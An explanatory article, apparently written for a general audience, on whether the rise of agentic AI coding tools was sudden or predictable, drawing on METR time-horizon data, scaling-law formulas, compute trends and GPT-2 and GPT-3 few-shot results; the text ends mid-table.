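# Was the shift to agentic AI sudden or predictable? Evidence from few-shot learning, language-model milestones and past forecasts

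## What "sudden" and "predictable" mean for progress in AI

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. In 2018 a typical one did a single narrow job, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. By late 2026 the best could write and test software for hours without human guidance. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent, and they disagree about whether agents arrived suddenly or could have been predicted from earlier trends.

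The disagreement is sharpest over the last weeks of 2025. In a February 2026 post republished by Simon Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, links the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Measured capability rose much more gradually over the same months. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. It is hard to see a shift from tools that don't work to tools that do in the 50% increase between the last two models.

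Both observations can be accurate, because people use "sudden" for several different claims, and "predictable" too.

### From single-task models to agents

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. Developers track a model's progress by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so a lower loss is better. If the model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half, its loss is 1 (using base-2 logarithms); if it always gives one quarter, its loss is 2. Researchers can't tell from the loss what a model can do for people, so they also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

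An agent is a language model plus some ordinary software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls that software the harness; it is also commonly called the scaffold. The model proposes an action, such as running a program's tests. The scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is done.

| Date | System | What was new |
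|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | BERT (Google) | One general model, which developers then fine-tuned, that is, trained further, for each separate task |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1.5 billion parameters; continued any text, and managed a few tasks, poorly, with no fine-tuning |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion parameters; picked up a task from a few examples in the prompt (few-shot learning) |
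| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | A chat assistant that followed plain requests |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | A much stronger model behind the same kind of assistant |
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers |
| February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | A scaffold that let a model edit files and run commands on a programmer's own machine |
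| November and December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | The models that many programmers credit with making coding agents dependable |

A list like this makes every change look like a jump. Companies release models on particular days, so the public would see jumps even if research progressed steadily. A user who skips two releases and tries the third sees a bigger jump than one who tries all three.

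### Why the charts use a logarithmic axis

Each gridline on a logarithmic axis multiplies the value by the same amount, rather than adding the same amount as on an ordinary axis, so 1, 10 and 100 minutes are equally spaced. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals then forms a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and a change of pace appears as a bend. On an ordinary axis, the same series looks flat for years and then rises steeply near the end of the chart, whichever year the chart ends. GPT-4's three and a half minutes would be about one per cent of the height of Opus 4.5's 320. METR chose a straight line on a logarithmic axis partly because, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports, an exponential curve fits the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

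Researchers usually state the growth rate as a doubling time. To turn it into a yearly factor, count how many doublings fit into twelve months:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year (2^1.71). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate of about 3.6 months, or about 10 times a year (2^3.33). The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* draws the same contrast. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the faster one by about 100.

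However, equal distances on this axis need not be equally hard to cover. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Whether a curve looks smooth or kinked therefore depends on the scale, and part of a fast climb may be due to the choice of scale.

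### Four claims inside the word "inflection"

When people call late 2025 an inflection, they may mean a level jump, a slope change, a threshold crossing or a forecast surprise. The table below uses invented figures to show how these differ. Its capability index is already logarithmic, with every 10 points representing one doubling.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
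| Old trend, unbroken | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Level jump | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Slope change | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Threshold crossing: capability | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Threshold crossing: share of work people hand over | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 55% | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| Forecast surprise: capability | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
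| Forecast surprise: prediction made in year 4 | | | | | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 |

A level jump is a one-time rise above the earlier trend, after which growth may return to its old rate. In year 5 the index is at 80, when the trend would have put it at 50. The trend was 10 points a year, so the extra 30 points make the jump worth three years of earlier progress. This way of measuring jumps comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a guide to the research group's study of past technologies. In its worked example, a quantity that had been growing by two units a year went from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, catching up to the trend after a long stall doesn't count as a jump.

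For a quantity that grows by doubling, the size of a jump ahead of the trend is the number of doublings times the old doubling time, minus the time that actually passed. Opus 4.5, the model at the centre of the programmers' stories, measured 320 minutes, up from GPT-5's 214. That is 0.58 of a doubling, which equals 114 days of earlier progress at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days. The two models were released 109 days apart, so by this calculation Opus 4.5 jumped five days ahead of the trend. The measurement is imprecise, though. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and at the top of it (holding GPT-5 at 214) the jump would be about eight months.

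*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It lists ten historical events that clearly exceeded a hundred years. Because the group was looking for jumps, the list is evidence that they happen but not much evidence of how often. The cut-offs also suit slower technologies better than AI, where months are a more sensible unit. With a doubling time of seven months, a ten-year jump would require a model to exceed its predecessor by a factor of about 145,000, and a smaller jump would already seem abrupt. Evidence for a jump in level would be a well-established trend line, a new point clearly outside its scatter, and later points on a parallel line above it. Later points that fell back to the old line would be evidence against a jump.

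In a slope change, the rate of progress changes permanently. In the table, the distance from the old trend after year 4 stays at 30 with a level jump, but goes 10, 20, 30, 40 with a slope change. A single high reading isn't enough to distinguish the two, so AI Impacts doesn't start a new trend until a second fast step has followed the first. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at judging research experiments, uses a more formal procedure. It fitted separate lines before and after every release date that left at least three models on each side, then chose the date where two lines improved the fit most over one. For one of its measures, that was 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. Picking the best date after seeing the data makes any break look stronger, so *TasteVal* also let the date vary in each of 1,000 resamplings when estimating the new rate. The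 result is a real slope change in the right month, but only on one measure of one skill.

How large a change must be to count as an acceleration is partly a convention. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that the slope of a general capability score rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024, a factor of 1.95, just under its threshold of 2 for an acceleration. A measured slope can also change when the models haven't. METR's doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it enlarged and revised its task set. A claim of acceleration is safest when several unlike measures change slope at the same time and when two lines predict later models better than one.

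The slope and level of progress can change separately or together. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt judged that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports both a one-off rise and a trend two to three times as steep for reasoning models on three of four measures.

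In a threshold crossing, capability improves smoothly but passes a point where usefulness changes sharply. An agent that ruins one job in three may take more time to check than it saves, while one that ruins one in ten may be worth using all day. Willison, whom Fowler quotes, reads November 2025 this way, saying that the models improved by increments and tipped over "an invisible capability line". This reading fits both the smooth chart and the programmers' excitement, but anyone can draw an invisible line afterwards wherever opinion shifted. The evidence for it would be stronger if someone had named the line beforehand, or if use jumped at about the same measured reliability in several trades. If use instead rises in proportion to the scores, there was no threshold.

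Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, examined when AI would suddenly become able to do many tasks. If a model's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, a modest improvement can take many tasks from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, which would surprise the people who do them. If the rate falls gently, the same improvement adds a few percentage points everywhere. In more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers, covering 41 models and text-based tasks from most occupations, the rate fell gently. A task ten times as long had a success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower, starting from 60%. This is decent evidence against sharp thresholds in office work generally, but weaker evidence about coding agents, because success drops much more steeply on METR's software tasks, as Mertens and colleagues point out.

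Forecast surprise is the gap between what people predicted and what happened, whatever the shape of the trend. In the table, the capability stays on its existing trend, but forecasters expected a slowdown, and their forecast is 32 points too low by year 8. Evidence of surprise has to come from dated, numerical forecasts, because memories of what "everyone" expected are unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses a forecast made on 14 January 2026, which gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for Opus 4.5, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. The interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the surprise rested partly on a noisy measurement.

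None of these is an inflection point in the mathematical sense, a point where a curve switches between bending upward and bending downward. A steady exponential has no such point, while an S-curve has one where growth starts to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what programmers mean. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses the term in the mathematical sense. It fitted S-curves to METR's data in February and projected a plateau in the near future unless there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. The plateau had not appeared by November 2026, when horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

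### Predicting the trend, the abilities and their usefulness

"Predictable" is ambiguous too. A forecaster might predict the size of a trend, such as how low the loss will go for a given amount of training compute, or how long the time horizon will be in a year. Predicting which abilities will appear along the way is a different task, for instance whether the next model will multiply three-digit numbers or repair an unfamiliar program. Even a forecaster who knows that an ability will appear may not know when it will be good and cheap enough for people to change how they work.

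Success at one of these carries over poorly to the others. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes six years in which capability improved predictably with computation and data, and an unresolved dispute over whether particular abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how researchers measure them. A model's abilities are also uneven at any one time. The same paper recounts an experiment in which 758 consultants did much better with a model's help on tasks within its abilities, and worse on a similarly difficult task outside them. An average score is little help in telling these two kinds of task apart.

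The trend, abilities and usefulness therefore need different tests. To check whether the size of the trend was predictable, one can fit a curve to earlier models and measure its error on later ones, as Epoch AI does at horizons of up to twelve months. Errors that keep growing in one direction are evidence against predictability. For abilities, the fair test is a list of specific tasks, with probabilities, written before the model existed. The list has to be more accurate than a simple guess that the next models will do whatever current ones almost manage. For usefulness, the test is a dated prediction about behaviour, such as the share of a firm's code that agents will write, and even a perfect forecast of capability may get the timing wrong by months. Fowler mentions that the Christmas break gave people who had been too busy a couple of weeks to try the new models. Measuring the models would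 not have revealed this cause of the December turning point.

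## How scale and data lower prediction error along a regular curve

Researchers have predicted a language model's loss better than any other number that describes the model, even though loss is a weak indicator of what the model can do for people.

### How a model's guesses become a loss

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each position the model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position depends only on p, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed:

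loss = −ln p

After the words "The capital of Italy is", a model that gives "Rome" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, and one that gives it 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. The average over a large body of text is the cross-entropy loss. These losses use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, and one bit (the base-2 unit) equals 0.69 nats. Raising e to the power of the loss converts it to a number of equally likely tokens, so a model with a loss of 2 nats is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 of them.

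During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that came next. Researchers then measure the loss on text held out of training, because a model could do well on familiar text by memorising it. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, since most sentences can continue in more than one way.

### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When data and compute were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N like this:

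L(N) = (N_c ÷ N)^0.076

N_c is a fitted constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. The formula is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the parameters, for example, cuts it by about 5%. The curve is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. The exponent was 0.095 for data and 0.050 for efficiently allocated compute, so ten times the parameters cut the loss by 16%, ten times the data by 20% and ten times the compute by 11%. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the model's shape had little effect on the loss, which changed by only a few per cent when they varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40.

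This formula has no floor, so it can't hold forever. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one after training more than 400 models at DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

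The table applies these values to a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, then to models with 10 and 100 times as many of each. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.690 |
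| Size penalty | 0.183 | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Data penalty | 0.311 | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Loss | 2.184 | 1.937 | 1.814 |
| Equally likely tokens | 8.9 | 6.9 | 6.1 |

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so each step to the right requires a hundred times more compute. The first step halves the sum of the two penalties, from 0.49 to 0.25, which lowers the loss by 11%. The second step halves the sum again. The loss therefore falls in a regular pattern, with each step lowering it by half as much as the one before.

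The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of Hoffmann's charts and refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann's paper had rounded β too coarsely, and Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, the floor is 1.82 and the three losses in the table become 2.17, 1.97 and 1.89, a change of 0.01 for the smallest model and 0.07 for the largest. Both versions give a smooth curve, but a small fitting error grows with extrapolation.

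### What was visible before GPT-3

Evidence that more text could beat cleverer methods is much older than large language models. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted to build a better grammar checker at Microsoft. Before inventing new algorithms, they trained four existing ones to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". They used up to a billion words of text, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in text and was still rising at a billion words. For "then" and "than", it went from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion, which removed two-thirds of the errors. Combining several algorithms by vote helped when the training set was small but lowered accuracy when it was largest.

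Banko and Brill could use so much text because they didn't have to label it by hand, since any well-edited sentence already contains the right word. They thought few other problems had this advantage. Next-token prediction has it too, and turned out to be useful for far more than grammar checking. The results on ten pairs of confusable words made the value of data clear, but nobody could have inferred this wider usefulness from them.

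Sixteen years later, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, looked for the same regularity in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Working at Baidu, they trained models on subsets of each data set, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model at every size. The error followed a power law in all four fields. Theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones lay between 0.07 and 0.35. For translation the exponent was 0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8%, whereas an exponent of 0.5 would have cut it by 29%. Because theory had not given the right exponents, researchers had to measure part of a curve before they could predict the rest. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper.

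*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) noted that earlier studies had shown that power laws exist but gave no way to predict a particular model's error, and that nobody had quantified the effect of model size. Kaplan and colleagues measured that effect for language models in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Their largest model had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, and they saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end. A careful reader could have roughly forecast how well a model of GPT-3's size would predict text, but wouldn't have known whether anyone would build one or that it would pick up new tasks from a few examples.

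### Growth in training compute

Predicting when loss will fall to a given level requires knowing how fast compute grows as well as how loss changes with compute. In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown five times a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of four to six times). At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase has been about 10,000 times. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

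Compute that grows fivefold each year increases a hundredfold in 2.9 years. If developers divide the increase evenly between model size and data, Hoffmann's formula implies that the penalties halve over the same period. Because the formula is a power law, steady exponential growth in compute brings the loss steadily closer to its floor. A sharp drop in the loss would need another cause, such as a better training method or a company suddenly spending much more than the trend.

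### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The clearest test of such a curve is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses. Here C is compute, c is the floor and the fitted exponent b is negative. The test text was OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and GPT-4's final loss fell on the curve.

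A forecast across a 10,000-fold gap could easily be wrong. With an exponent of 0.15, as in the worked example above, the distance to the floor would fall to 25% of its starting value, but with an exponent of 0.10 it would fall only to 40%. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that a developer can forecast the loss of its own next model. It is weaker evidence about what outsiders could have known. OpenAI published a chart but did not state the forecast's error as a number, and it withheld GPT-4's size, data and compute, so nobody else could have made the forecast or can check it now.

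### One law for each training recipe

The laws were less reliable as a guide to dividing compute between model size and training data. For ten times more compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Developers largely followed this advice, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

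Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments to the parameters are as training proceeds. A run does best if the adjustments shrink to a small size just as it ends. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for every model and had taken the results for shorter runs from the middle of longer ones, where the adjustments were still large. This made training on less data look worse than it was, which eventually contributed to their advice to favour bigger models. Kaplan's models were also mostly much smaller than Hoffmann's, and the best-loss curve bends slightly as models grow.

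DeepMind made this mistake with its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann's formula gives it a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25. To correct the imbalance, the team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large mixed collection, though Hoffmann and colleagues warn that its larger training set may have contained some of the test text. Their fixed-budget experiments had used at most about 1/190 of this compute, so they had also successfully extrapolated to a new scale. But anyone who had extended Kaplan's curve would have been surprised by how well Chinchilla performed for the compute it used.

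The formula also gives the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. With compute fixed, adding parameters means training on fewer tokens, and the loss is lowest where α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. For Chinchilla, which used 20 tokens per parameter, the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues make both products about 0.028, so its split was almost exactly optimal. The originally published constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which would put the optimum at about 70 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio barely changes with scale because it depends on compute only through the difference between α and β, which is close to zero.

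That ratio applies to models trained to predict text from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same kind of formula to diffusion models, which fill in many tokens at once. The exponents were similar, but the best mix used 2.2 to 6.7 times more data, with a correspondingly smaller model. The evidence that the ratio also depends on the source of the text is more mixed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann's results give an optimal size of 40 billion parameters on one collection of web text and 73 billion on another. However, the two figures come from different fitting methods, and the lower one relies on constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, so some of the gap is probably an artefact of the fitting.

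Developers also deliberately depart from the optimum. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects many users may spend more on training to get one. Van Duijn and colleagues calculate that Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, more than ninety times the Chinchilla ratio.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the smaller of Hoffmann's original runs and tested it on the larger ones. The formula describes the full set well, but its forecasts got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widened. OpenAI's success over a much larger gap doesn't contradict this, because OpenAI had built its training system specifically to behave alike at every scale and needed to forecast only one path, not every combination of size and data.

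### Who pays for the next step

Neither formula predicts whether a company will buy the compute, so a forecaster in 2020 who fully trusted the scaling laws would still have had to guess how much investors would pay. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

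Some sources of growth in training compute are also temporary. The compute in leading training runs is growing 5 times a year, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the world's total supply because other organisations hold much of it. Once the two companies hold most of it, they can grow only as fast as chip production, and the world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI equipment and data centres. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers will reach that length around 2027.

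In late 2024 and 2025, many observers thought that pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, had stalled. They often conflated three claims: that the loss had stopped following its curve, that companies had stopped adding compute, and that extra pretraining compute was no longer the best use of money. The third has the most support. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes companies turning to the training of reasoning models, which for a time gave comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. It quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief, as saying that "pre-training isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up". Companies could make that spending decision even if the loss were still following its curve. There is less public evidence on the first claim, because outsiders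 rarely see the loss of the largest models. The poor extrapolations found in 2026 are evidence against the formula's accuracy, but they don't show that larger runs have stopped lowering the loss.

### Whether the text will run out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers trained small models on very large amounts of text. Their estimate was higher than an earlier one partly because models can learn from the same text several times. Epoch AI, which published the study, says this repetition multiplies the effective stock by two to five.

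Developers can train on very different amounts of text per parameter, which helps explain why that range is so wide. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run that used the full stock of 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and need about 2.7 × 10^28 operations. That is 54 times Grok 4's compute, or two and a half years of growth at the current rate. At Llama 3's ratio of 1,875, a model of just 160 billion parameters would use up the stock with less compute than Grok 4.

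If training data ran out, the data penalty in Hoffmann's formula would stay constant, while larger models could still reduce the size penalty. At 300 trillion tokens the data penalty would be about 0.04 nats, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla, so little of it would be left to remove. This estimate extrapolates the formula to more than 200 times Chinchilla's data, well beyond where anyone has shown it to be accurate. The formula also does not show how much a few hundredths of a nat would matter in practice.

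### A smooth loss can hide a new ability

The value of a small improvement in loss is hard to judge because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a new model raises its typical probability for the right answer from 1% to 90%. The model has become useful at arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0045 nats, which is too little to see on a chart of total loss. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements".

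Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, explains why models trained only to predict text acquire other abilities. Keeping track of what a character in a story knows and wants, for example, helps a model predict what that character will say next. Training therefore indirectly favours such skills whenever they lower the error. Nolfi argues that researchers can extrapolate the overall error from smaller models but can't necessarily do the same for specific abilities. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss and even its success rate on a set of programming problems, but still reported that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

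## How language models came to learn tasks from a few examples

Few-shot learning was one of the abilities that researchers had not predicted from the loss curves. Until GPT-3 appeared in 2020, developers usually fine-tuned models instead.

### One labelled data set for each task

Google's BERT is the standard example of the earlier practice. It learned from unlabelled text by filling in hidden words, using the words on both sides. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) showed that a developer could then adapt the model to a task by adding a single output layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each possible label. To sort film reviews, the developer fine-tuned the model on reviews that people had labelled. Answering questions about a passage required a different output layer, a different labelled data set and another round of training, which produced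 a second model. BERT set records on eleven tasks and raised the best score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, by 7.7 points to 80.5.

Fine-tuning was also laborious. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, that each new task typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. People, by contrast, can usually manage a new language task after one instruction or a couple of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues also worried that a powerful model trained on a narrow data set would pick up accidental patterns in the data, so that a high benchmark score would exaggerate the model's skill.

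### What the model does with a prompt

One of the tasks that Brown and colleagues invented was to remove stray symbols from a word. A prompt of this kind, with three made-up examples, reads in full:

```
Remove the extra symbols from each word.
g.a!r/d-e n = garden
w/i.n!t e-r = winter
p!l a.n/e-t = planet
b.r-i!d/g e =
```

The model receives all five lines as one piece of text and predicts the next token, as it did in training. If the examples work, the model gives "bridge" the highest probability.

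The examples in a prompt change only the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes at each position in the text. They influence the answer only because the model can use the activations from earlier lines while processing the last one. Its parameters stay fixed, so a new prompt without the examples starts from the same model. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples. A one-shot prompt contains a single example, and a zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction.

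### GPT-2's early signs

OpenAI had tried something similar a year earlier. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reasoned that web pages contain many tasks along with their answers. An English article may quote a French sentence and then translate it, so a model has to translate to predict the article well. They collected about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to and trained four models on them, the smallest with 117 million parameters and the largest, GPT-2, with 1.5 billion.

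Without any fine-tuning, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage; people score 89. The score, called F1, measures how well the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs, but it often relied on crude shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. To get a summary of a news article, Radford and colleagues typed "TL;DR:" after it. The summaries scored 21.4, barely higher than the 21.0 for three random sentences from the article. But removing "TL;DR:" lowered the score by 6.4 points, so a cue in plain text was already enough to steer the model towards a task.

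GPT-2's developers called all these tests zero-shot because the model received no further training. But the prompts for translation and factual questions contained example pairs, so they would now be called few-shot. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the factual questions correctly, while the smallest model answered less than 1%. On French-to-English translation, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs. Even this score surprised the developers, because they had tried to filter out pages in other languages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. They judged GPT-2's zero-shot performance "far from use-able" in practice, but scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

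### GPT-3 at eight sizes

OpenAI kept almost the same design for GPT-3 but made it much bigger. Brown and colleagues trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of size. They tested all eight with zero, one and a few examples. The table gives the few-shot results as percentages. In TriviaQA, the models had to answer trivia questions without looking anything up. The SuperGLUE score is an average over eight language-understanding tasks.

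| Parameters | TriviaQA | SuperGLUE | Removing symbols | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 50.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 56.2 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 56.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 60.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 64.3 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 63.6 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
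| 13 billion | 57.5 | 66.9 | 27.3 | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 73.2 | 67.2 | 100 | 80.4 |

Scores on TriviaQA rise at every step, and someone who hadn't seen the last row could have guessed its score to within about ten points. But six models in a row do very poorly at addition, and the last gets every two-digit sum right.

Part of this abruptness comes from the choice of model sizes. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is roughly two to three times as big as the one before, but the last is 13 times as big as its predecessor. Three-digit addition may have improved gradually within that gap, but there are no models of intermediate size to show whether it did. The spacing doesn't explain the jump in two-digit addition, where accuracy rose from 12% to 56% when the model doubled in size.

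Memorisation doesn't explain it either. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in their test and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake more typical of calculating an answer than of recalling one.

Larger models also made better use of examples. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models kept losing points by giving words that could have continued the sentence instead of ending it. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format made it clear that the word had to end the sentence. They raised the largest model's accuracy from 76% to 86% but lowered the smallest model's from 43% to 22%. Before GPT-3, doubling a model's size had added only 1.5 points on this test, and some researchers had concluded that building larger models was the wrong approach. With examples in the prompt,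 a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion, so some of the apparent slowdown had come from how researchers posed the question.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* describes few-shot behaviour as "mostly absent" in GPT-2, but results from the eight sizes of GPT-3 suggest that it developed more gradually. The model with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-2, answered 20% of the TriviaQA questions correctly with no examples and 32% with examples. It was trained on much more text than GPT-2, so the two aren't perfectly comparable, but a model of that size could clearly gain 12 percentage points from examples.

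### Where fine-tuned models stayed ahead

On most established benchmarks, GPT-3 still lost to models that had trained for the task.

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
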